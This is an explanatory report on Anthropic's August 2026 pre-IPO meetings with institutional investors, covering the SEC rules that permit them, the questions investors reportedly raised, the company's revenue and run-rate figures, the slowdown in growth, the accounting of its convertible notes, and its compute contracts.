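# Investor concerns in Anthropic's August 2026 pre-IPO meetings

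## The August meetings and how they are known

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude models. Former researchers and executives of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021, and OpenAI is still its main rival. Anthropic is strongest in sales to businesses, which pay more than individual users do. In April 2026 it passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to figures from the payments firm Ramp in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Part of the growth came from Claude Code, an assistant for programmers. In May the company reported run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of more than $47 billion, and investors in a private funding round valued it at $965 billion. As a public benefit corporation, it must by law balance shareholders' profit against a stated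 public purpose and the interests of the people it affects.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic was preparing an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. In the weeks up to mid-August, its executives met privately with large investors who might buy shares. Almost everything outsiders know about those meetings comes from the press, mainly a Wall Street Journal article of August 10–11 and a CNBC report that followed within three days.

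### From confidential draft to priced shares

A US IPO begins with a registration statement on Form S-1. Most of it is the prospectus, which sets out the company's accounts and the risks it sees. Companies may first submit a confidential draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft but had not yet set a price or number of shares.

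SEC staff then review the draft in private, send comments and wait for revisions. Under the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded*, a company must publish the registration statement and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before any road show, the formal tour on which executives and bankers market the shares. Early investor meetings can take place while the prospectus is still secret, as the August meetings did.

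Anthropic filed publicly on October 26, with the price range left blank on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The range followed on November 10, at $70 to $78 a share, which would value the company at up to $1.4 trillion, according to *Anthropic to seek $1.4 trillion valuation in blockbuster IPO* (Morrow and Gold, 2026). In the last step, the company and its banks agree on a single price. By November 19, *Anthropic’s blockbuster IPO raises the stakes for its enterprise AI business* (Estrada, 2026) described the IPO as complete.

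This timetable ran later than people close to the company had expected. In August, the Journal's sources spoke of an IPO in September or early October. On August 21, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic expects to match SpaceX’s record IPO size or top it* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that the public filing could come as soon as the end of that month. So the investors in the August meetings were evaluating a company that might list within weeks, and they had no public prospectus to check its answers against. The Information's *What Anthropic's IPO Investors Want to Know*, written while the filing was still pending, described the prospectus as the first full financial picture that public investors would get.

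### The rule that permits early meetings

The US Securities Act of 1933 normally bars a company from offering its shares, in writing or in speech, until it has filed a registration statement (section 5(c)). After that, the company may make spoken offers, but written ones must be in a formal prospectus (section 5(b)(1)). A confidential draft does not count as a filing for this purpose, so without an exemption Anthropic could not have discussed the offering with a fund manager until October 26.

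Two exemptions cover early investor meetings, known as "testing the waters". Section 5(d) is for "emerging growth companies", a class with an annual revenue ceiling of $1.07 billion in 2019. Anthropic took in roughly $10 billion in 2025 and did not tick the emerging-growth box on its prospectus cover. That leaves Rule 163B, which has given every company the same freedom since December 2019. The SEC explained its reasoning for the rule in *Solicitations of Interest Prior to a Registered Public Offering* (2019).

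The rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Exemption from section 5(b)(1) and section 5(c) of the Act*, allows such meetings only with institutions, so even wealthy individuals are excluded. The institutions must be either "qualified institutional buyers", which generally own and invest at least $100 million in securities of unaffiliated companies, or institutions that meet the SEC's lower "accredited investor" standard. The company needs only a reasonable belief that its guests qualify, and its bankers may speak for it.

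Rule 163B lets a company discuss any subject, including strategy, accounts and price, orally or in writing, before or after it files. Liability restrains what the company says, because each communication legally counts as an offer. Investors who go on to buy can sue over a materially false statement or a misleading omission, and the general anti-fraud laws also apply. The SEC first wrote that a company's early statements "must not conflict" with its later registration statement, but recast the sentence as guidance after commenters objected that a company might change its message after hearing from investors. A finance chief still has good reason to keep to generalities while the accounts are under review, which may be part of why the August meetings were as general as CNBC's sources described them.

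The rule also doesn't require a company to file what it tells investors in these meetings, which is why no official record exists. The advocacy group Better Markets had asked the SEC to make companies file the written materials, so that the public could compare early claims with the prospectus. The SEC declined, partly on the law firm Davis Polk's argument that much of the exchange is oral and a filing requirement would miss the most substantive part. SEC staff can ask to see the written materials during their review. Their letters to a company become public no earlier than 20 business days after its registration takes effect, according to BDO's *New Accommodations for Nonpublic Review of Draft Registration Statements*. For Anthropic, that means the second week of December 2026 at the earliest. Another rule, Regulation FD, requires companies to publish important information they have given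 to selected investors, but it covers only companies that already have registered shares or report to the SEC.

Rule 163B is very probably the legal basis for Anthropic's meetings, because section 5(d) is not available to a company of its size and the guests were all large institutions. This is an inference, since neither Anthropic nor its banks have confirmed it publicly. Press accounts use the trade's phrase for such meetings without citing the rule. Financial News' *Anthropic IPO Countdown Begins...Investor Meetings Start* (2026), a Korean report of July 16, called them "Test-the-Waters" meetings for institutional investors, though it also understated the company's valuation by a factor of ten. An undated Newsquawk headline, *Anthropic is testing the waters with meeting about a potential IPO*, credits the same words to CNBC's David Faber and may refer to a later round of meetings.

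### July to mid-August

CNBC first reported the meetings on July 15. *Anthropic is lining up investor meetings ahead of a potential fall IPO* (Tolomia, 2026) relayed its report that Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase were leading the IPO and scheduling meetings for the coming weeks to gauge appetite before the road show. The Information later wrote that mutual funds and other large investors were due to meet the company "over the next several days". It expected them to ask how Anthropic would secure compute (the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centers, used to train and run AI models), what the rise of Chinese models meant, and when existing shareholders would be free to sell. The last question was especially relevant because Anthropic was considering making rank-and-file employees sell their stock on rigid schedules, a restriction that usually applies only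 to top executives.

The Journal's article appeared late on August 10, New York time. The Currency, an Irish business site that licenses Journal articles, carries its opening. The Journal reported that Anthropic was meeting potential investors "to shore up confidence" in what could be the largest IPO ever, offering assurances about its rapid growth and its plans for responding to a growing public backlash against AI. It named three new challenges that were leading investors to look at the business more critically: the popularity of cheaper AI systems from China, tensions with the Trump administration, and opposition to data-center construction across the United States.

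The Chinese-language news site Phoenix (凤凰网) gives the fullest retelling of the rest in *消息称Anthropic最快9月上市 向投资者淡化模型竞争等挑战* (2026). According to Phoenix, investors had in recent weeks pressed executives on all three matters and asked how each could affect the company's growth. The Journal took the conversations as a sign of continuing uncertainty about who would win the AI race and how financially stable the companies underpinning the industry were. Executives played down Chinese competition and told investors that the company was concentrating on the most advanced AI models. They told some investors that Anthropic planned to expand the use of AI in healthcare and biology, which they thought would ease some of the ill feeling toward AI. The company had not announced a price or timetable. OpenAI would probably list afterwards, perhaps as late as 2027.

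An English summary, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pitches Healthcare AI as Answer to Public Skepticism*, differs from the Phoenix (凤凰网) report on one point. It says Anthropic told investors that most users want the best model available at the time. Phoenix attributes that argument to public remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and other American AI leaders, who also said that Chinese systems usually trail the best models by at least several months. Phoenix's version is probably more accurate, because it gives more detail and separates the private answer from the public remarks. If so, all Anthropic is known to have told investors about China is that the threat was small and that the company was busy building the best models.

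The second report, from CNBC, is summarized in WorldPing's *Anthropic CFO Krishna Rao is leading early IPO meetings with investors*, a short brief that reproduces CNBC's headline and subheading and links to the original. According to CNBC, Rao, the chief financial officer, was leading the meetings, which had covered "big-picture themes" such as the Claude models and the company's management, but not valuation. The news agency dpa-AFX ran a version on August 13 as *Anthropic Holds Early Investor Meetings Ahead Of Potential IPO* (2026). In Hong Kong, now財經's *美股IPO丨Anthropic與投資者舉行早期溝通 尚未談估值* also credited CNBC and added, citing two unnamed people, that some investors expected Anthropic to seek a valuation of $2 trillion or more. That figure came from the investors' own analysis, not from the company. GDN Online's *Anthropic revenue surges 14 fold in Q2* goes further, citing sources who said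 on Thursday, August 13, that the meetings had left out specific financial figures altogether.

Rao is the only executive these accounts name as being in the meetings. According to Fortune (2026), he was a private equity investor at Blackstone before joining Airbnb, where he helped raise more than $10 billion in equity and debt, including through its IPO.

### Whether the accounts conflict

The Journal and CNBC differ more in tone than in substance. The Journal describes executives under pressure, while CNBC describes a general introduction, and a meeting can be both. The Journal's account contains no financial figures or valuation, but "assurances" about growth can be given without numbers. CNBC's reporting later in August was closer to the Journal's. Wealth Professional's *Anthropic chases a record US$2 trillion debut on Wall Street* says CNBC reported that Rao had taken questions on competition,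 on pressure on profit margins from open-source models, and on how a data-center slowdown would affect the company. "Open-source" here refers to what are more precisely called open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware.

*Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026), a Bloomberg story of August 15, cited documents showing that Anthropic was telling prospective investors its preliminary revenue for the quarter and that its adjusted operating income had been positive. This seems to conflict with what sources had said two days earlier, that the meetings left out specific financial figures. GDN Online printed both claims a few lines apart without remarking on the conflict. Most likely, either Anthropic gave investors the figures in writing and kept the talks general, or it began sharing numbers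 after the first conversations. Bloomberg did not say how or when investors received them. CNBC's report therefore does not show that large investors knew nothing of Anthropic's accounts in August.

Reports also differ on whether valuation was discussed. The Philadelphia Inquirer agreed with CNBC that Rao's briefings had "skirted" the subject. According to Wealth Professional, The New York Times reported that Anthropic's bankers had told potential investors the offering could value the company at about $2 trillion. CNBC's sources attributed the same figure to investors' own calculations. The reports are compatible if Rao avoided the subject while the banks raised it separately, which is a normal division of labour before an IPO.

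By October the company was openly presenting figures. The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO* describes Rao and other executives briefing major investors on the latest results at the San Francisco headquarters that month. Reports of that briefing are evidence about a different meeting, when investors had a more recent quarter to ask about.

### Questions and answers on record

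The table lists each concern in the August accounts. Two are questions that The Information expected investors to ask, and no later report confirms that anyone did.

| Reported question | Reported answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| How might the company's new challenges affect its growth? | Assurances that growth was rapid, with no figures reported from the meetings | Wall Street Journal, in The Currency and 凤凰网 |
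| Are cheaper Chinese models a threat? | Executives played the threat down and said the company was concentrating on the most advanced models | Wall Street Journal, in 凤凰网 and PYMNTS |
| Will open-weight models squeeze profit margins? | Continued improvement in its models will let Anthropic keep charging a premium | CNBC for the question, New York Times for the answer, both in Wealth Professional |
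| What could tensions with the Trump administration do to growth? | No answer reported | Wall Street Journal, in 凤凰网 |
| What would opposition to data centers, or a slowdown in building them, do to the company? | No answer reported on construction itself | Wall Street Journal, in 凤凰网; CNBC, in Wealth Professional |
| How will Anthropic respond to public hostility to AI? (No separate question reported) | More use of AI in healthcare and biology should ease some of it | Wall Street Journal, in 凤凰网 and PYMNTS |
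| What is the company worth? | Rao's briefings avoided the subject | CNBC, in now財經; Bloomberg, in The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| How will Anthropic secure compute? (Expected beforehand) | No answer reported | The Information |
| When can existing shareholders sell? (Expected beforehand) | No answer reported | The Information |

The New York Times reported that executives had made the argument about premium prices, and CNBC reported the question about margins. No one has reported that executives made the argument in answer to that question.

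The list does not include AI safety, or regulation except where it involves the administration or data centers. The retellings of the Journal and CNBC reports mention no investor questions about either. This is only weak evidence that investors did not ask, because news reports cover a few themes from many hours of talk.

Every account relies on anonymous sources. Some of the Journal's sources took part in the discussions, but readers cannot tell whether a given remark came from an investor, a banker or someone at Anthropic. This matters because a fund that hopes to buy cheaply gains from stories about doubts, while a bank gains from talk of $2 trillion. Anthropic declined to comment to Bloomberg and did not immediately answer PYMNTS. No transcript or slide deck has come out, and the number of meetings and the names of the funds are not public. Only "some" investors heard about the healthcare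 plan, so what investors were told may have varied between meetings.

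## Whether revenue could keep growing

With the figures available in August, Anthropic's executives could easily assure investors that revenue was growing rapidly. Run-rate revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May and more than $65 billion by the end of July. The July figure became public on August 17. Anthropic had already shared it with investors in its regular financial updates, according to a Reuters story in Cyprus Mail (2026).

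Investors could also see actual sales. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) gave revenue of $4.73 billion for the first quarter and a preliminary figure of more than $11.5 billion for the second, based on documents Bloomberg had seen. The preliminary figure exceeded Anthropic's own forecast, which Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) put at $10.9 billion.

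### How Anthropic calculates its run rate

The prospectus later set out how Anthropic calculates its run rate, as *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) describes. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds 12 times one month's subscription fees. For example, if usage fees were $4 billion over 28 days and subscription fees were $1 billion a month, the run rate would be $52 billion plus $12 billion, or $64 billion. If usage fees were 10% higher over the next 28 days, the run rate would rise by $5.2 billion, although Anthropic would have taken in only $400 million more than in the previous 28 days.

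Anthropic warns in the prospectus that the figure does not replace revenue under US accounting rules (GAAP), is not a forecast and has not been independently verified. Holidays can affect it, and it can include fees from customers who the company later finds have broken its usage policies.

Neither the $47 billion nor the $65 billion was audited revenue or money that Anthropic had earned over a year. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. In *Anthropic*, a June note for the research firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) estimated that GAAP revenue for 2026 would be between $35 billion and $44 billion. That now looks too low, since revenue for the first nine months alone was $33.2 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

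Some commentators distrusted the run rates because they came from Anthropic. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) replied in May that the company had published them when announcing its funding rounds, and that lying to investors who had just put in $65 billion would be securities fraud. Investors in August could also multiply second-quarter revenue of $11.5 billion by four to get $46 billion, close to the run rate reported in late May. The prospectus later confirmed the revenue figures for both quarters.

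Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI was harder. Bloomberg put OpenAI's run rate at over $40 billion in August, but its story for Fortune (2026) warned that the two companies may calculate the figure differently. Anthropic counts everything customers spend on Claude through cloud partners as revenue, and books the partner's share as a cost. OpenAI counts only what is left after the partner's share, according to Goldman Sachs analysts cited in 赵's *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. If a customer pays $100 through a partner that keeps $20, Anthropic reports $100 of revenue and OpenAI would report $80. Rolfes estimated that the $47 billion might shrink to between $25 billion and $35 billion without the partners' share and sales to Amazon and Google, which are also shareholders.

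### Who pays, and for what

About 80% of revenue came from businesses, by Rolfes's estimate. The number of large accounts grew very quickly. More than 1,000 customers were spending at a rate above $1 million a year by April, double the number two months earlier. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives the prospectus figures for September 30, which count revenue actually received over the previous twelve months and are therefore a stricter measure:

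| Revenue from the customer over twelve months | Number of customers |
|---|---|
| $100,000 or more | More than 11,900 |
| Above $1 million | More than 1,900 |
| Above $10 million | About 250 |

A year earlier, only a little over 950 customers had reached $100,000.

Programming is the main use of Claude. In February, Claude Code had a revenue run rate of $2.5 billion, about 18% of the company's $14 billion. That share probably understates how much Anthropic depends on programmers, because many of them also use Claude through other companies' tools. Rolfes put Anthropic's share of the market for coding in large companies at 54%, and saw this as both a strength and a risk. Companies that have built Claude into their software process won't easily switch. But if demand for AI coding levels off, Anthropic's revenue base will narrow before other uses have grown enough to make up for it.

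Most of these customers pay by use, at a set price per token, a fragment of a word that a model reads or writes. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an interview given before the prospectus came out, Rolfes quoted prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written for Claude Opus 5, and twice as much for the stronger Fable 5. A programming task in which Opus 5 reads two million tokens of code and writes 100,000 therefore costs $12.50. A company whose engineers run 10,000 such tasks a day pays $125,000 a day, and if they start giving the model longer tasks, the bill goes up without a new contract.

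Anthropic's revenue can also fall within days if a customer's finance department caps usage or sends simple tasks to a cheaper model. Traditional software companies sell annual licences, so they can predict most of their next year's revenue. Rolfes called Anthropic's revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual", and expected the company to move towards charging per completed task so that customers could predict their bills.

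### Customers' doubts about their AI bills

There was public evidence well before the August meetings that customers were reconsidering their spending on AI. In early June, Axios reported a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, in which 40% said that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. An early investor in Anthropic told Axios that companies were starting to notice how much they spent on Claude. Matt Rogers, chief executive of the household-appliance company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called concern over costs the fairest criticism of AI so far, though he had an obvious interest in saying so because Anthropic, his main rival, filed for its IPO that day.

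This evidence is only suggestive. Bain asked about savings, and a company that has saved little may still be paying for faster product development, or may plan to spend more until the savings come. The most striking story in the Axios article, that a company accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month, came from a consultant who did not name the client. It is hard to believe without more detail, because at a run rate of $47 billion, Anthropic was taking in about $3.9 billion a month, and this one accident would have accounted for about an eighth of that.

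Anthropic could answer these doubts by pointing to how much existing customers had increased their spending. The prospectus gives its "net revenue retention" as approximately 900% at the end of September, which means that a group of customers was spending about nine times as much as the same group had a year earlier. Rolfes had guessed 140% in June. However, because the measure compares spending over a full year, it would barely show a change of mind among customers in the summer of 2026.

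A second reply is that prices will fall but revenue need not fall with them. Rolfes cited Vercel, a company whose platform gives web developers access to Claude and other models. In July, the average price per token on Vercel's platform fell by 13.6%, but customers used 59% more tokens, so their total spending rose by 37%. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after the observation that more efficient steam engines increased the consumption of coal. But according to 赵, figures from Ramp showed that by October companies' AI use was still growing fast while their spending was flat at best, as cheaper open-weight models gained share. Vercel's customers are developers building products on AI, and they may increase their use more than ordinary companies do when prices fall.

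### The October figures

On October 14, Anthropic told investors at a private meeting in San Francisco that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. *Anthropic营收增速下滑，AI股遭抛售，市场重新审视增长与资本开支* (吕, 2026) reports that the company also announced positive cash flow and its second adjusted profit in a row. *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the adjusted profit as Anthropic's first, which does not match the documents Bloomberg saw in August. The article also notes that the Financial Times' source did not explain how the company defined profit.

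The growth was enormous by ordinary standards but still disappointed investors. The Information's *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation* reported that some attendees left expecting the company to restrain its valuation target. Shares in companies that rent out AI computing power fell sharply the same day, with CoreWeave's down 15%. 吕 points out that US inflation figures were also higher than expected, so Anthropic's results were not the only cause.

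An amended prospectus on November 2 raised the third-quarter figure slightly, to $16.96 billion. The table uses figures from that prospectus, and the first-quarter figure is the half-year total minus the second quarter. The quarterly accounts follow GAAP but are unaudited.

| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Revenue added | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.73 billion | | | –$1.67 billion |
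| Second quarter | $11.56 billion | 144% | $6.8 billion | +$0.97 billion |
| Third quarter | $16.96 billion | 47% | $5.4 billion | –$0.57 billion |

Press reports in October gave the last growth rate as 45% or 46%, because they worked from the earlier, rounded figures.

Revenue growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms, with the amount added falling from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. The slowdown was therefore more than the drop in percentage growth that nearly always occurs as a company gets bigger.

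The slowdown was also concentrated in the last two months of the quarter. The former stock analyst Henry Blodget calculated this the day after the meeting, in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* (Blodget, 2026). He started from the July run rate of $65 billion, which implies about $5.4 billion of revenue in that month. This leaves $11.4 billion for August and September together, or growth of only 3% to 4% a month. The final revenue figure puts it a little over 4%. Between the end of 2025 and July, the run rate had grown by about 33% a month. Blodget also noticed that Anthropic had not given investors a September run rate, and suspected that the number was unimpressive. Ehsan later calculated from the amended prospectus that it was about $71 billion, which means growth of between 4% and 5% a month since July.

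The August meetings therefore took place just as growth was slowing, which outsiders could not have known. Executives may have seen the first signs in their daily usage figures, but they would have learned little from two weeks of summer data.

### Why growth slowed

Price cuts explain only a small part of the slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from the amended prospectus that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without these reductions, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%, still far below 144%. The $600 million excludes business lost to cheaper suppliers, for which no figure is available.

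The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts more weight on product quality. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he writes that people disliked three successive versions of Claude Opus (4.7, 4.8 and 5), that the stronger Fable model had data-retention issues, which Anthropic discusses in the prospectus, and that OpenAI's rival model Astra was impressive. The run rates give this some support. OpenAI's rose from over $40 billion in Bloomberg's August report to about $50 billion at the end of September, a faster rise than Anthropic's from $65 billion to $71 billion. The comparison is rough because the companies count revenue differently and the date of the first OpenAI figure is unclear. The Financial Times also had to correct an earlier report that put the second OpenAI figure at about $68 billion.

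The summer season is a weaker explanation for the slowdown. Offices are quieter in August, which immediately affects revenue at a company paid by use. Blodget objected that September should then have brought a recovery, and that seasonal effects rarely show so strongly when a product is new. Revenue grew by about 111% in the second quarter of 2025 and 76% in the third, based on figures from Morningstar and from Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026), which provides the half-year total needed for the calculation. Growth therefore slowed that summer too, but less severely, and the amount of revenue added each quarter was still rising. A single earlier summer is weak evidence for or against a seasonal effect.

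Blodget also considered whether Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, which he called a high-quality problem. In the third quarter, the company spent $5.0 billion on short-term contracts for computing power, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. A company with idle machines would not do this, though some of the capacity may have gone to training new models rather than serving customers.

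The run rate rose by roughly 14% in October, to about $81 billion on October 31, which counts against the gloomier readings. Mowshowitz had predicted such a recovery. In mid-October 赵 had relayed a calculation that Anthropic needed to grow by 10% to 13% a month to reach the $100 billion run rate that the market expected by the end of the year. October's growth exceeded that, and from there, reaching $100 billion would take growth of about 11% in both November and December. A rebound of this size would be surprising if companies had reached the limit of what they would pay for AI, or were leaving for cheaper models in large numbers. Temporary causes, such as unpopular models, the season and perhaps a shortage of capacity, fit the pattern better. However, I would not put much weight on one month, because 28 days of usage can move the figure so much, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that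 run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

### The $80.7 billion loss

The prospectus also reported that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Its operating loss, the amount by which the costs of running the business exceeded revenue, was only $693 million.

Most of the difference came from convertible notes. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares instead of taking repayment in cash. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 million, with the right to exchange the loan for 10 million shares. At $10 each, those shares are worth $100 million, the same as the loan. If the value of a share rises to $30, they are worth $300 million. The company records the note at its current value, so the debt in its accounts rises from $100 million to $300 million. The $200 million increase counts as a loss, although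 the company has paid nothing and its business may be doing better than ever.

Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May, and the notes rose in value with it. The Associated Press puts the resulting charge at $94 billion for the first nine months, of which Ehsan attributes $21.9 billion to the third quarter. That leaves roughly $72 billion for the first half, or about nine tenths of the net loss. OpenAI's accounts show a similar gap between operating loss and net loss, which capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts at $20.9 billion and $60.4 billion.

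The charge reflects a real cost. When the notes convert into shares, the noteholders get part of the company for less than it is then worth, and everyone else's stake shrinks. But the price IPO buyers pay should already account for those extra shares. Mowshowitz regards the notes as effectively converted already. After conversion, there is no debt left to revalue, so the charges stop.

The operating figures are more useful for judging the business. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.67 billion in the first quarter and an operating profit of $974 million in the second, so the positive adjusted result investors heard about in August was positive even without the adjustments. Tully adds that operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half, of which only $482 million went on equipment and other capital spending. The adjusted profit of $1.62 billion for the half-year is more flattering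 than the operating result because it excludes share-based pay, which uses no cash but dilutes shareholders.

In the third quarter, adjusted profit rose slightly to $2.46 billion but fell from 19% to 15% of revenue. Under ordinary accounting, Anthropic returned to an operating loss of $567 million. It attributed the loss mainly to expensive short-term computing power, and also to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations.

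## The bill for computing power

Computing power is cheaper under long contracts than under the short-term ones behind Anthropic's third-quarter loss. By November the company had signed about $900 billion in commitments, mostly for computing power. In August, the contracts with publicly announced prices totaled only roughly $175 billion.

### Why Anthropic buys years ahead

At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei said Anthropic has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If it buys too little, customers may go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may not earn enough to pay for it. Amodei said the company therefore plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile. Taken literally, this means Anthropic expects about a nine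 in ten chance of doing better than its plan. But he said this before Anthropic signed most of the contracts described below, so it is weak evidence of how cautious those contracts are.

Price is another reason to commit early. In the third quarter, the expensive short-term contracts cost Anthropic $5.0 billion, about half of its compute bill.

Anthropic uses compute both to develop models and to serve customers. Training a model takes a very large amount of computing before the model brings in any revenue, and the cost doesn't depend on how many customers it later attracts. Serving means running the finished model each time someone sends a request, so that cost rises and falls with use.

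Most of Anthropic's compute goes to development. Its compute and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026 were $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). Downing (2026) estimates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of that went to serving customers. This is consistent with the $2.4 billion that Kahn (2026) gives for serving in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Kahn also puts the computing cost of research at $9.7 billion, which exceeds the total for all purposes. That figure may be the entire research budget, including salaries.

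Serving customers looks very profitable, costing $2.4 billion against $16.3 billion of revenue, while the company as a whole roughly breaks even. If demand weakened, Anthropic could train less, but it would still have to pay for much of the capacity it had reserved, and its models could fall behind.

### The main contracts

The terms below come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), on the October prospectus, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), on the November 2 amendment. The Broadcom figure comes from *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter on the October filing.

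| Supplier | Amount | Term | Anthropic's right to cancel | Public in August? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right | Yes, as more than $100 billion over ten years |
| Google (cloud services) | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right | No amount announced |
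| Broadcom (leases of Google chips) | About $161 billion | Five-year leases | Not reported | A supply deal, with no amount announced |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | For a serious breach, or for any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered | Yes, as $30 billion |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 | Yes, as $1.25 billion a month |

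Anthropic owes the minimums to Amazon, Google and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. For example, if it has spent only $90 billion with Amazon by April 2036, it must pay the remaining $20 billion, subject to some adjustments. Sean calculates that the three minimums total about $34 billion a year if spread evenly over their terms.

The Google arrangements are the hardest to follow because there are several of them. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and Broadcom helps make them. Anthropic rents Google's cloud services, leases TPU systems through Broadcom, and has agreed to buy more TPU capacity from Google and other providers for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It estimates that this last agreement will cost $125 billion to $150 billion, depending on prices and how much capacity arrives. An earlier press report put the Google Cloud commitment at $200 billion over five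 years. Zinner could not tell whether that report and the prospectus cover the same agreements.

The Broadcom leases are connected with a change of strategy. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the Anthropic Direct programme, under which partners find the land and power and run the data centers, while Anthropic leases the equipment inside them. The company expects this to cost less over time and to make it less dependent on cloud providers that compete with it. Tully reports that Anthropic will buy the chips itself in some cases, and that chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data center's cost. Anthropic would then own hardware that loses value as newer chips appear, a risk that cloud providers usually carry.

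SpaceX's contract has one of the largest headline figures but is the easiest to leave. SpaceX, which merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI earlier in 2026, disclosed the original deal in its IPO filing. Under the terms, which Willison (2026) quoted on May 20, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June, and either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. The first site, Colossus 1 in Memphis, supplied more than 300 megawatts, according to the business website Verdict. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026), a reconstruction of the company's finances from public sources, reports that Colossus 1 holds more than 220,000 Nvidia chips.

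By October, further deals had raised the maximum to $120.5 billion, and the monthly fee was due to reach about $3.1 billion once all the capacity was ready in December. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as the initial periods ended, it would stop paying by the end of June 2027 and would owe at most nine months of fees from October 2026, or about $28 billion. But SpaceX has the same right to end the deals, and it sells AI models that compete with Claude.

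Investors in August could find some of this in company announcements. The investment firm InterCapital counted about $145 billion, with $100 billion for Amazon and up to $45 billion for SpaceX. Another $30 billion for Microsoft, which AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* dates to November 2025, brings the total to about $175 billion. Investors knew only the quantity for Google and Broadcom, about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027 through 2031. The news site Forkast also reported a $10 billion, six-year deal for a hydro-powered data center in Norway.

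Anthropic signed some of the contracts after the August meetings, so the gap between $175 billion and $900 billion does not measure what it kept from investors at the time. It began entering into the Anthropic Direct agreements around the end of September and was still amending its deals with Google and SpaceX in October.

### Why the reported totals differ

The press has published at least seven totals for Anthropic's commitments. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) gave the first, $518 billion, four weeks before the prospectus became public. The others come from the October filing or its amendments.

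| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $441 billion | Tully, October 27 | The 70% of seven contracts, worth $630 billion in all, that Anthropic cannot cancel |
| $518 billion | Almazora, September 29 | The compute bill as reported before the public filing |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini, October 26 | $417 billion of deals that start in 2026 or 2027 and last one to 20 years, plus the TPU capacity for 2028–2031 |
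| Up to $750 billion | Kahn, October 26 | At least $475 billion of cloud services, plus chip deals |
| About $800 billion | Parekh and Mowshowitz, October 28 | Contracts added up supplier by supplier |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo and Sean, from the November 2 amendment | All signed purchase commitments and leases, without the TPU capacity for 2028–2031 |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes, from the November 10 amendment | The same, through 2045 |

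Most of these totals can be reconciled by addition. The October amounts for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX add up to $389.9 billion, and smaller cloud companies such as Nscale and Lambda bring that to Kahn's $475 billion. Adding the $161 billion of Broadcom leases gives $636 billion, close to Tully's starting figure of $630 billion. The later TPU capacity raises the total to between $761 billion and $786 billion, which rounds to $800 billion. Kahn's $750 billion is probably lower because it excludes interest. Forlini puts the rent on a five-year lease at $125.2 billion without interest, and substituting that for the $161 billion reduces the higher total to almost exactly $750 billion.

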